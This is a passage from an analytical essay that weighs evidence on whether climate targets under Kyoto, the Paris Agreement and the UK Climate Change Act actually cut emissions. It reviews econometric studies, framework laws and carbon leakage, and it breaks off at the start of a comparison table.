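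This history strongly supports the claim that subsidies created the early market. Without them, private buyers would have bought few panels at 2000 prices, and the factories would have grown more slowly. The evidence that climate targets produced the subsidies is weaker. Germany had taken on an emissions target under Kyoto, but the movement against nuclear power was also a major reason for its support for renewables. China wanted exports and jobs, and it expanded its home market as European demand weakened. Xinhua reports that UNEP credits a combination of climate, energy, environmental and industrial policies with slowing the growth of China's emissions over the past decade. Nobody has a good way to estimate how many of those policies China would have adopted without a climate target. Solar panels had also been getting cheaper since the 1970s, before any country had an emissions target under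 a UN treaty.

The dates are a bigger problem for claims about Paris. The 2015 agreement can't have caused subsidies that began in 2000 or 2011. It may have helped solar power spread faster afterwards by encouraging governments to plan for more of it and banks to lend for it, but most of the drop in price had already happened. Kyoto and the European renewable energy goals have a better claim to some of the credit, and they worked through laws that paid people to put panels on their roofs.

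## The case that targets followed trends already under way

Governments choose which treaties to sign, and few will spend years negotiating terms they expect to break. A good compliance record may therefore show only that they promised what they were going to do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), a year before the Kyoto Protocol. They were answering scholars who had found that states usually keep their agreements without any threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement hardly matters.

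They compare this conclusion to that of a school board member who has supported cuts to rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and decides that rehearsing is a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

To allow for difficulty, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty can require large cuts and still be shallow. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it, and the paper cites economists who concluded that polluters were already prepared to make them. (This isn't decisive, since companies may have cut early because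 they saw the treaty coming.)

The paper also uses a simple model to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both would gain if both cut, but each does better still by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. With the paper's numbers, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to hold both countries to a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't hold them to more than about 37%. Emissions cuts are probably harder to enforce than tariff cuts, because a country that retaliates by burning more coal also harms the countries that kept their word.

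Kyoto's record mostly fits this account. Russia and Ukraine met targets that required no action from them. The United States, which would have had to make real cuts, never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far above its target. The fifteen older EU members fit the account less well, because they accepted a real cut and exceeded it. But the EU has a court that can punish members for breaking its laws, so even their record doesn't show that deep targets work without enforcement.

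### Decarbonization before and after Paris

If the Paris targets did more than record existing trends, one might expect the world economy to have become cleaner faster after 2015. Raftery's team found that it did, with emission intensity falling by 3.1% a year compared with 1.1% before, but their earlier period began in 1960. In *We'll Always Have Paris*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. (2024) compared the eight years before and after the agreement and found the global rate essentially unchanged, at about 2% a year.

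Pielke defines the rate of decarbonization as the annual fall in emission intensity, counting only carbon dioxide from energy. Among the 20 countries that emit the most, decarbonization sped up in 14 and slowed down in 6. The 14 produced 39.2% of world emissions in 2023 and the 6 produced 41.4%, which helps explain why the global rate hardly changed. Pielke (2026) repeated the calculation in *Energy Transition* for the full decades before and after the Paris Agreement and found that the rate rose only from about 1.9% to 2.1% a year.

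The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement about the years before Paris, but it can't explain the disagreement about the years after 2015. Raftery's team puts the fall in intensity after 2015 at 3.1% a year, while Pielke puts it at 2.1% for almost the same years. Pielke's figure looks sounder because it is close to the one that Smeeton's totals imply.

Emissions growth slowed after Paris even though the trend in intensity hardly changed. Smeeton reports that carbon dioxide emissions grew by 18.4% in the decade before Paris and by only 1.17% in the decade after. Emissions grow at roughly the rate of economic growth minus the rate of decarbonization. On Pielke's figures, faster decarbonization accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of the slowdown, which was well over one percentage point a year. The rest would have to come from slower economic growth, for which climate targets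 deserve no credit, or from emissions sources that Pielke leaves out, such as deforestation.

China has a large influence on the global rate. It was among the fastest decarbonizers in the G20 between 2015 and 2025, cutting its intensity by a third or more, but Pielke counts it as slowing down because its intensity fell even faster in the previous decade. If Paris sped up some of the 14 countries while China slowed for unrelated reasons, the global rate would not show the agreement's effect.

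The country figures don't establish such an effect either. The United Arab Emirates sped up the most in Pielke's first comparison, after it opened nuclear reactors it had ordered in 2009. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* gives a more encouraging count. Economies in which emissions are falling, or rising more slowly than output, now produce 92% of world GDP, up from 77% in the decade before Paris. But this test is easy to meet, because any fall in emissions per unit of output is enough.

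Pielke also splits intensity into the energy used per dollar of output and the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. Nearly all of the decline since 1990 came from using less energy per dollar, which he attributes to economies getting richer and more productive. This split probably understates the contribution of clean power, because his data measure solar and wind by the electricity they generate but coal by all the heat it releases, most of which a power station wastes. When solar panels replace a coal plant, recorded energy use falls, so some of the benefit shows up as lower energy use per dollar.

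The main limit of the comparison is that an unchanged rate means Paris had no effect only if the rate would have stayed the same without it. Without Paris, decarbonization might have slowed as China ran out of easy efficiency gains, or sped up as solar power got cheaper. Pielke acknowledges that his analysis can't establish what caused the changes in individual countries, yet he also concludes that the data show "no global effect of the Paris Agreement". They show only that decarbonization didn't accelerate globally, which is a weaker claim. He also points out that deep cuts by 2050 would require decarbonization of about 8% a year, but falling short of that rate wouldn't mean that Paris had no effect.

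Pielke has a stronger case when he criticises the claim that Paris saved the world from 4 or 5°C of warming. In *The Paris Delusion*, he traces the highest projections to scenarios in which people would burn more and more coal per person. Energy researchers were already disputing that assumption in 2017, and by 2020 actual emissions were far below those scenarios.

### A goal that no single government can miss

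Other critics think the temperature goal made it easier for governments to do little. In a 2014 *Nature* article, David Victor, a professor of international relations, and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, urged governments to abandon the 2°C goal. They wrote, as quoted in UC San Diego's *'Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal'*, that the goal had let politicians "pretend that they are organizing for action" when most had done little. They thought it also let governments neglect preparations for future warming. Kennel added that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to".

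Victor and Kennel wanted to replace the 2 degree limit with a set of indicators, including greenhouse gas concentrations and the heat stored in the oceans. Victor argued in The New York Times' *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) that goals change behaviour when people measure progress with indicators that respond to their actions within a few years, and that global temperature responds too slowly.

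The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, replied that Victor and Kennel's arguments "don't hold water". He later wrote a spoof news story set in 2027, in which world leaders replace 2°C with a limit on ocean heat measured in joules and Victor declares that governments can no longer pretend to act. The criticism is fair, because no government controls ocean heat any more than it controls the global temperature. At least one of the proposed indicators therefore has the fault that Victor and Kennel found in 2°C.

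In *This is the only climate target that really matters* (2016), Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, argues that because the 2°C goal is collective, nobody can hold any one government responsible if the world misses it. No scientific formula can divide the work fairly among countries, so every government can say that its policies are in line with the goal. He proposed a goal of zero emissions, which every country would have to reach and which lets the public judge a government by whether its emissions are rising or falling.

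Many governments have since announced net-zero targets, which come close to what Geden wanted and identify who has to act. But because these targets are for net emissions, governments can count on somebody removing carbon dioxide later.

Geden (2015) had already complained, in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, that modellers kept the 2°C limit feasible in their models as emissions rose by assuming large removals after 2050, mostly from growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The crops would need about 500 million hectares, one and a half times the area of India. In some cases the assumption doubled the amount that the world could still emit. In 2007 the IPCC had reported that emissions had to peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. Its next assessment included paths on which emissions were still higher in 2030 than when the assessment was published,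 but then fell by 6% a year. Advisers had once thought that cuts of more than 3% a year were infeasible.

Geden attributed the changes in the models to political pressure on scientists. In Scientific American's *Little Chance to Restrain Global Warming to 2 Degrees, Critic Argues*, Bill Hare of Climate Analytics rejected this and said the models had changed because researchers better understood how technologies spread. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton said it would be unscientific to declare the 2°C goal impossible. Hare and Oppenheimer may well be right about the modellers' motives, but Geden's criticism of the result still holds, because governments missed one deadline after another and could still say the goal was achievable.

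UNEP's new benchmark for 1.5°C similarly relies on large removals after an overshoot. Its head, Inger Andersen, told journalists that 1.5°C "is still the goal" but that the world must now approach it "from above" (Al-Monitor, 2026). UNEP at least says openly that the world will pass 1.5°C, which is closer to the candour Geden asked for.

### Do targets replace action?

Geden also makes the stronger claim that ambitious UN targets have served as "a substitute for action", in which case they could do more harm than good. He reasons that politicians use words, decisions and actions to satisfy different audiences, so a government can please voters who care about the climate by announcing a target and please industry by not acting on it.

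He offers no data for this, and it would be hard to test. Governments would have ambitious targets and weak policies if targets replaced action, but also if targets had no effect. To show harm, a researcher would need evidence that governments did less because they had a target. Pielke's global rate rose slightly after Paris, which gives no sign of harm but doesn't rule it out, for the same reason that it doesn't rule out a benefit.

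In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) give a reason to expect the opposite effect. They argue that the public dislikes it when politicians back down from treaty commitments, and that a clear target helps voters tell who is doing so. A government that has announced a target would then face more public disapproval for inaction than one that never promised anything.

Targets could also do harm by being too ambitious. *The Ambition Trap* (2025) warns that governments under pressure to promise ever more may make pledges they lack the will or capacity to carry out, leading to widespread failure. So far this is mostly a warning. In Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate*, experts tended to find the more ambitious pledges more credible, the opposite of what one would expect if governments were already in this trap.

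### Whether later targets get deeper

Defenders of climate targets can accept that the first Paris pledges were shallow and argue that they prepared the way for deeper ones, as happened with the Montreal Protocol. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, and within five years governments had agreed to phase them out completely. Comparing emissions just before and just after the first agreement would have missed most of the eventual reduction.

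The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Downs and colleagues find a similar pattern in trade policy. In the 1990s, governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and also made violations much easier to punish. The previous trade system had authorised sanctions only once. Under the Paris Agreement, governments are expected to strengthen their climate plans every five years, but the agreement has no comparable penalties.

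Its record on this is poor so far. Many governments raised their 2030 targets around 2021, but almost none of the 40 governments covered in Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* had updated them again by late 2025. Andersen said that countries had made three attempts to deliver on their Paris promises and "each time they have landed off target", according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian.

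Cheaper technology may do more than penalties to help governments keep and strengthen their climate promises. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. As solar power and batteries get cheaper, governments have less reason to break a promise and can make a bigger one. But they would also cut emissions more without any promise, so a target that looks much more ambitious in tonnes could still require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

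## The case that targets work only through national law and policy

A third view is that a target does little until a law, a carbon price or a regulator makes people act on it. Germany's solar subsidies fit this view, because a law that guaranteed a price for solar power got panels onto roofs, whatever the goal behind it. If this view is right, emissions should fall faster in countries that pass more climate laws, and a target should make more difference in countries with more climate policies.

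### Counting laws

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, tested whether countries that pass more climate laws become cleaner faster. They counted 1,092 laws and government orders aimed at cutting emissions in 133 countries, and compared the counts with each country's emission intensity from 1999 to 2016. Their model compares each country with itself over time and controls for income, trade, weather, the quality of the legal system, and changes that affected every country in the same year, such as the falling price of clean technology.

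They estimate that each new law lowers a country's emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% during its first three years and by 1.79% after that. Together, the laws lowered emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 15% of what the world would otherwise have emitted, but the laws offset only about a third of the growth in emissions since 1999.

Legal force seems to matter. When Eskander and Fankhauser separated acts of parliament from executive orders, each act more than three years old was associated with about 2.5% lower emissions intensity, while the orders had no detectable effect. They also estimate that a law has nine times as much effect in the country with the strongest rule of law as in the one with the weakest. That figure is less informative than it looks, because the model assumes that a law's effect is proportional to the country's rule-of-law score and fits the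 data no better than a version that treats all laws alike.

A bigger problem is that governments may tend to pass laws when coal plants are closing anyway. The number of laws would then rise as intensity falls, even if the laws do nothing.

### What a target adds

In *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (2026), Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues come closest to testing the third view directly, because they study targets and policies together. They collected 3,917 policies that 43 countries introduced between 2000 and 2022. These countries, which include most of the OECD plus Brazil, Russia, India, Indonesia, China and South Africa, produce about four fifths of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

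The count includes everything from carbon taxes to information campaigns, so one policy matters much less here than one law does for Eskander and Fankhauser. Each goes with a fall in emission intensity of about 0.055%, and twenty of them with a fall of 1.1%. To estimate the total effect, the researchers calculate what each country would have emitted with no policies:

emissions without policies = actual emissions × e^(0.000554 × number of policies)

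China had about 245 policies by 2022, so the formula implies that its emissions would have been about 15% higher without them. Across the 43 countries, the total difference is 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022 and 27.5 billion tonnes over the whole period.

The researchers then let the link between policies and intensity differ between countries with and without a target. They use an interaction term, an amount that the model adds to the effect of each policy only if the country has a target. A term of zero means that policies are associated with the same fall in intensity in both groups, and a negative term means that the fall is larger in countries with a target.

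For countries with an absolute target, meaning a percentage cut from their 1990 emissions, the term is −0.00154 per policy, so a hundred policies multiply intensity by e^(−0.154), or 0.86, a fall of about 14%. For relative targets, set against a forecast or per unit of output, the term is −0.00077 and the fall is about 7%. In countries without an absolute target, a hundred policies are associated with a fall of less than 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An absolute target in a country with no policies also makes no detectable difference. In this model, then, neither policies nor absolute targets have much effect alone, almost exactly as the third view predicts.

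The main doubt is that the countries with these targets are mostly European, because 1990 was Kyoto's base year, and they differ from the rest in other ways. The model removes permanent differences between countries, but a typical European policy may also be stricter or better enforced than one elsewhere. The researchers count only national policies, so EU-wide measures, such as the emissions trading system, could make the national ones look more effective. They got a similar result when they replaced the target with whether a country belonged to the EU or was a close trading partner. Membership of the International Energy Agency, which is made up of mostly rich countries, also gave a similar result, so the target may just be a marker for being rich and European.

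Arvanitopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't establish causality. But they find a slightly larger effect when they compare intensity with the number of policies three years earlier, which is some evidence that the policies came first.

The result on targets is also hard to reconcile with the total of 3.1 billion tonnes. Six emerging economies account for 1.8 billion of it, and most of them had no target measured against 1990 emissions. If policies do almost nothing without such a target, most of those savings disappear. China's target for emissions per unit of output might preserve some of them, but relative targets make up only 5% of the observations, so the estimate of their effect rests on little data.

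The paper's abstract also says that dedicated energy or climate ministries make policies more effective, but the estimates don't really support this. Countries with such a ministry start with lower intensity, but each additional policy goes with a smaller fall than in countries without one. At a hundred policies, the total reduction is about 7% with a ministry and 10% without. Too few countries had net-zero targets or independent advisory bodies for the researchers to test the effect of either.

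### Why another team found only 69 large drops

The 69 large drops in emissions that UNEP cites come from *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first used an algorithm to search for sudden breaks in each sector's emissions in 41 countries, compared with similar countries. They then looked for explanations in a database of about 1,500 policies, which produced the 63 matches. Sector emissions fell by an average of 19% at each break, and together the breaks reduced emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

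Arvanitopoulos and colleagues describe this as an order of magnitude below their own estimate, although the two teams studied similar countries and years. Most of the difference comes from what each method can detect. The search for breaks detects only drops of at least 4.5% to 13%, so it would miss a hundred policies spread over twenty years if each lowered emissions by a fraction of a percent. Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* that most climate policies work slowly, by making new equipment more efficient. A boiler standard, for example, takes effect only as old boilers wear out.

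Counting policies has the opposite weakness. If intensity falls for an unrelated reason while the number of policies grows, the model can attribute the fall to the policies. The total from the 69 breaks is therefore probably closer to a minimum, and the larger totals could easily be too high. The 69 breaks also don't show that more than 1,400 policies failed.

Stechemesser and colleagues also found that most policy instruments reduced emissions more when combined with others. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs were associated with an average emissions drop of about 32% as part of a mix and 13% alone. Taxes were the exception and worked about as well or better alone. But even if all 41 countries matched the average successful reduction once in every sector, they would close only 26% of the 2030 emissions gap.

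Bob Ward of the London School of Economics objected that the study overlooked the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set a long-term target and a system for pursuing it but did not itself produce a sharp break in emissions. Framework laws like this one are hard for either method to assess because they mostly lead to other policies, which the researchers count separately.

### The UK Climate Change Act

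The Act sets a target for 2050, which Parliament has tightened from a 60% cut in emissions to 80% and, in 2019, to net zero. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) explains how the rest of the Act works. The government must set carbon budgets, which cap the country's total emissions over five years, about twelve years ahead. Five-year totals allow for a cold winter or a recession while limiting cumulative emissions. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget and reports on progress every year. The government must reply to the committee but can disagree with it.

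The Act requires the government to have a plan capable of meeting the budgets, but doesn't prescribe any particular policy. The High Court has twice ruled that a plan did not meet this requirement.

The UK met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and is well on the way to meeting the fourth, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were half their 1990 level. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply.

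As with Kyoto, meeting the budgets was partly luck. The third budget allowed 2,544 million tonnes, and the official total was 2,153 million, 15% less. The committee attributed most of this surplus to outside factors. Utility Week reports that about half came from caps in the EU's emissions trading system that were tighter than the UK had expected. Those caps were climate policy, but the Act didn't create them. The pandemic also helped, as did an economy smaller than forecasters had predicted in 2008.

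The committee has influenced whether governments carry unused emissions into the next budget, as the Act allows. In 2019 ministers carried over 88 million tonnes against its advice, though they later said they wouldn't use them. In 2024 the committee warned that carrying over the whole third-budget surplus would allow emissions to rise. Getting back on track would have meant cutting emissions twice as fast as the government planned, according to Carbon Brief's *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses surplus*. This time the energy secretary, Claire Coutinho, gave up the surplus.

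The end of coal power is the best candidate for an effect of the Act itself. In 2013, when EU carbon prices were low and the government had carbon budgets to meet, it introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations. The tax that topped up the EU price rose from about £5 a tonne to £18 by 2017, and coal's share of electricity fell from 40% in 2012 to 7% in 2017. Stechemesser and colleagues detected major drops in power-sector emissions in 2015 and 2016. They found no major drop following a policy in any other part of the British economy, as INET Oxford acknowledges in *Our Climate Policy Explorer shows which climate policies succeeded*.

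The target appears to have worked by putting a price on emissions, but the Act's contribution is uncertain. The tax also raises a lot of money, which gives the government another reason to impose it. It took effect alongside renewable energy subsidies, stricter air pollution standards and the announcement of a coal phase-out. A student project, *Did the UK's 2008 Climate Change Act actually work?*, compared the country with a "synthetic UK", a statistical stand-in whose emissions tracked the UK's before 2008. It found lower transport emissions after the Act but no detectable effect on total carbon dioxide. This is weak evidence either way, because the financial crisis hit in the same year as the Act.

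The UK now has two targets that offer a more useful comparison. It has pledged under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% from 1990 levels by 2030, and the Act requires it to meet a sixth carbon budget for 2033 to 2037. The government's October 2025 plan includes enough cuts to meet the carbon budget, as the law requires, but not the Paris pledge. The committee found credible plans for only 44% of the cuts needed by 2030.

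That fits the view that a legal duty to plan matters more than an international promise. But a plan for a later date is also easier to write. The cuts for the sixth budget depend on a rapid expansion of carbon removal in the 2030s, and the government hasn't explained in any detail how that will happen. The Act made ministers produce a plan that adds up on paper, but that doesn't ensure the cuts will happen.

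### How framework laws change governments

Carbon Brief counted 69 countries with climate framework laws in October 2025, up from four when the UK passed its own. For *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues interviewed 73 people involved in climate policy in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand about what such laws had changed.

Many interviewees described changes inside government. A New Zealand adviser explained that a department head with a limited budget first asks what the law requires the department to do. Officials who wanted money for climate work could point to the statute. Irish local authorities had no staff working on climate before 2021, according to one interviewee, and all of them created such posts after Parliament strengthened the law that year.

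The wording of the laws made a difference. Irish public bodies must make decisions "consistent with" the national climate plan, and interviewees linked this to greater accountability. New Zealand's law allows public bodies to consider its targets "if they think fit", and the courts have confirmed that they have no general duty to do so. But New Zealand's government must respond to its advisory commission, which makes the commission's reports hard to ignore. Germany's government did not have to respond to its own expert council.

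Germany's law made each ministry responsible for its own sector's emissions and required an immediate action programme from any ministry whose sector exceeded its annual limit. Interviewees said this made it clear who was failing. It did less to make ministries work together. By early 2024, German politicians were debating whether to change the sectoral targets.

This helps explain how a target could affect emissions through a law, but not by how much. Averchenkova and colleagues say the effect on emissions is harder to assess, and many of the people they interviewed had worked on the laws or campaigned for them. Some interviewees were sceptical, and most often blamed a change in the political climate for a law's failure to deliver. The researchers also warn campaigners that an ambitious but badly implemented law can create "a false sense of comfort". Geden similarly complains that targets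 replace action, and evidently this can happen even when a target is written into law.

### A law without a consensus

The Climate Change Act had almost unanimous support in 2008, when 465 members of the House of Commons voted for it and only five Conservatives voted against. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, had pressed a reluctant Labour government to legislate. In May 2024 Coutinho, a Conservative, still wrote of the government's "unwavering commitment" to the carbon budgets. By October 2025 her party was in opposition and had promised to repeal the Act, which she compared to 1970s central planning. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party then leading the polls, had also promised to drop the net-zero target.

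The June 2026 vote on the seventh carbon budget showed how far the consensus had broken down. The budget requires a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels over 2038 to 2042. The Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Holder's *'A decisive moment'* reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens backed it, while the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it. A day earlier, the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement, which did not block the budget, regretting that it would raise energy prices and push industry abroad.

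In the Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*, its chair, Nigel Topping, welcomed the result as giving businesses and investors "long-term certainty". That seems too strong when two large parties want to undo the system behind it. A private member's bill to repeal the Act is already before Parliament, though few such bills become law without government support. A future government with a majority could repeal the Act with an ordinary vote. Until then, ministers who want to abandon a carbon budget have to change the law openly, whereas they can miss the 2030 Paris pledge without asking Parliament.

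## What causal studies of the Kyoto and Paris treaties found

Supporters and sceptics of climate targets disagree first about whether the treaties caused any cuts. Economists have tested this mostly on the Kyoto Protocol, because it gave binding targets to some countries but not others. Several studies find that a Kyoto target lowered a country's emissions by about 7%. One other study estimates a 34% reduction, and another finds very little evidence of any effect. The studies differ mainly in how they estimate what emissions would have been without the treaty.

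The simplest method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in emissions in countries with targets and subtracts the change in countries without them. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) found that between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007, average carbon dioxide emissions per person rose by 4% in countries that took on Kyoto targets and by 20% in the others, a difference of 16 percentage points. This difference is the effect of the treaty only if emissions in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is unlikely because the group without targets includes China and India.

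### Matching similar countries

One remedy is to compare only similar countries. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, began with 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. Across all of them, a Kyoto target was associated with emissions about 17% lower, after allowing for population and income. They then estimated how likely each country was to take on a target, given the growth of its economy, population and emissions, and paired each country that had a target with the most similar one that didn't. This lowered the estimate to about 10%, and reweighting the countries to make the groups even more alike lowered it to 7%, the figure they trust most.

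The estimated effect shrank each time the comparison got fairer, so a better comparison might shrink it further. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso acknowledge that rich countries could have made the same effort without Kyoto. Their graph of high-income countries shows that emissions in those with and without targets moved almost in parallel until the early 1990s and then diverged, which they take as support for their method. But governments agreed on the protocol only in 1997, and most ratified it in 2002 or later, so something other than a Kyoto target must have started the divergence.

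### The International Criminal Court as an instrument

Governments may have accepted targets because they privately expected their emissions to fall, and matching can't correct for expectations that researchers don't observe. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to address this problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that predicts whether a country takes on a target but has no other connection with its emissions. Researchers then use only the differences in targets that the instrument predicts.

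Their main instrument was membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. Governments that liked binding international institutions tended to join both the court and the Kyoto Protocol, and joining the court shouldn't itself affect a country's emissions. They also used each country's earlier population growth and other countries' membership of the court, giving the most weight to large and nearby countries. In a sample of 40 countries, they estimated that a Kyoto target lowered domestic emissions by about 7%.

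This approach has a weakness, because governments that favor international courts may also favor climate policy. Aichele and Felbermayr respond that comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of any such preference, as long as the preference stays constant. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso combined court membership with two other instruments in their larger sample and found a much bigger effect, about 23%, but a standard statistical test cast doubt on whether the instruments were valid.

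### A Canada made of Nevada

In *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) used synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for each country from a weighted mix of places without a target:

effect = actual emissions − (weight₁ × emissions of place 1 + weight₂ × emissions of place 2 + …)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. An algorithm chooses them so that the mix matches the real country as closely as possible before the treaty, in emissions and in features such as economic growth. The gap between their emissions after the treaty is its estimated effect.

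In a working paper, Almer and Winkler (2015) studied 15 western countries and found very little evidence that Kyoto lowered emissions in any of them. They compared the countries with two sets of stand-ins, one made from countries without targets and the other from US states, which never had a Kyoto target and resemble Europe more closely. In the first set, Canada's stand-in was about 65% United States and 25% Malta, with a little Albania. In the second, it was 73% Nevada, 17% District of Columbia and 10% Delaware.

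Almer and Winkler tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce by running the same calculation for places that had no target. They counted a country's gap as significant only if it was larger than the gaps in all 19 of these runs, after allowing for how well each stand-in had fitted beforehand. The only reduction that passed was 12% in Belgium in 2005, and it passed only in the comparison with US states. On average, the 15 countries emitted slightly more than their stand-ins. The results were similar when Almer and Winkler measured the effect from 1997 or 2004 instead of from ratification, and when they used emissions per unit of output.

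The method can detect a large shock. Almer and Winkler also built a synthetic Poland, and by 2000 the real country's emissions were below those of its US stand-in by 42% of their 1989 level. But the method's errors could easily hide a real effect of 7% in one country. Averaged over the 15 countries, the typical error before the treaty was already about 7% of base-year emissions for the US stand-ins and about 10% for the stand-ins made from countries.

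Some stand-ins also became unreliable in later years. Norway's emissions in 2010 exceeded those of its US stand-in by 77% of their base level, a gap that Kyoto can't plausibly explain. A large coal plant in Nevada closed at the end of 2005, and the next year the gap jumped by 16 to 20 percentage points for Canada, Spain and Norway, whose stand-ins were mostly Nevada. The closure doesn't explain Almer and Winkler's finding, because they got much the same result without Nevada and Delaware, but it shows how much one local event can distort an individual estimate.

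### Group averages

In *The Kyoto protocol*, Maamoun (2019) reached the opposite conclusion with a related method, generalized synthetic control. The method estimates the trends and shocks shared by countries without targets, measures how strongly each country with a target responded to them before it had one, and projects that country's emissions without the treaty. In a Climate Foresight interview, *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun says emissions in the ratifying countries were about 7% below this "No-Kyoto" path. She argues that studies of individual countries miss the effect because the treaty is collective.

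Looking at the group average helps because random errors partly cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every country in the same direction, such as faster growth in the comparison countries for unrelated reasons. Averaging also can't fully explain the disagreement with Almer and Winkler, whose average shows no reduction either.

The largest estimate comes from de Silva and Tenreyro, who used data on 186 countries up to 2018 and gave extra weight to countries whose decision to sign or stay out looked unlikely. Signing Kyoto was associated with 34% lower carbon dioxide emissions, and signing the Copenhagen Accord with 14% lower. Having a target that the researchers could quantify was associated with a further reduction of about 10%. The 10% estimate comes largely from Copenhagen, because more than 40% of its signatories gave no number, while every country with a Kyoto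 commitment had one.

A 34% effect is hard to believe. It would mean that the thirty Kyoto countries that emitted 8,864 million tonnes in 2012 would otherwise have emitted about 13,400 million, 42% more than in 2005, despite a deep recession. De Silva and Tenreyro explain that emissions rose steeply in the countries that didn't sign, so Kyoto's effect was mainly to stop its members' emissions from rising too. Their explanation assumes that Germany and Japan would have followed the same path as fast-growing economies. The extra weighting barely changed the estimate, which suggests that it did little to make the comparison fairer. The Copenhagen result is even less reliable, because it was no longer consistently significant when they tracked emissions year by year after signing.

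De Silva and Tenreyro also estimate that emissions are 19% lower in countries with a national carbon tax and 27% lower in those with an emissions trading scheme. They estimated these effects separately from those of the treaties, but many Kyoto countries belong to the EU's trading scheme, so the same reductions may appear in both results. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the scheme cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. If Kyoto lowered Europe's emissions, the carbon market was probably one of the main ways it did so, which fits the view that targets work through law and policy.

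### Did the emissions move abroad?

Kyoto's quantifiable targets covered 23% of world emissions, so a 7% cut in the countries with those targets would lower the world total by less than 2%, and by even less if some of the emissions moved elsewhere.

Aichele and Felbermayr calculated each country's carbon footprint, which is its domestic emissions plus the emissions from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. They traced components through supply chains, since a car assembled in one country may contain steel from another. Kyoto targets lowered domestic emissions by 7% but did not lower footprints, and may have raised them. Net carbon imports, as a share of domestic emissions, rose by about 17 percentage points. They conclude that leakage, the resulting increase in emissions abroad, cancelled out the domestic savings.

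*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) found the same tendency in trade between pairs of countries, where a Kyoto target raised the carbon in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8% and made those imports about 3% more carbon-intensive.

Imports offset part of the cuts that rich countries reported. According to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations' Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*, Europe's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 6% between 1990 and 2008, but by only 1% once traded goods are included. It is less clear how much of this Kyoto caused, because China joined the World Trade Organization just before most countries ratified Kyoto in 2002. The share of emissions embodied in trade was about 9% until then and reached 15% by 2007. Cheap Chinese goods would have displaced some European production even without a climate treaty.

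Aichele and Felbermayr repeated their analysis without China and still found a rise of 16 percentage points. This removed China from the group of countries without targets, but European imports from China stayed in the data. Their 17-point average also appears to give small economies the same weight as large ones, which makes it a poor guide to how many tonnes of emissions moved. Between 1995 and 2007, net carbon imports rose from 17% to 63% of domestic emissions in Sweden and from 98% to 156% in Switzerland, but only from 10% to 11% in Germany, and they fell in Japan.

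Other estimates of leakage are lower. An article on the economics site VoxEU estimates that the extra carbon imports caused by Kyoto in 2005 equaled about 40% of the domestic savings, or about 12% if the savings were at the high end of estimates. Simulations that Aichele and Felbermayr cite mostly predict leakage of 15% to 25%. Some leakage is likely, but the evidence that it cancelled out Kyoto's savings comes from a comparison of 40 countries during China's export boom.

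### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What stands in for a world without Kyoto | Effect on domestic emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | Similar countries without targets | 7% lower |
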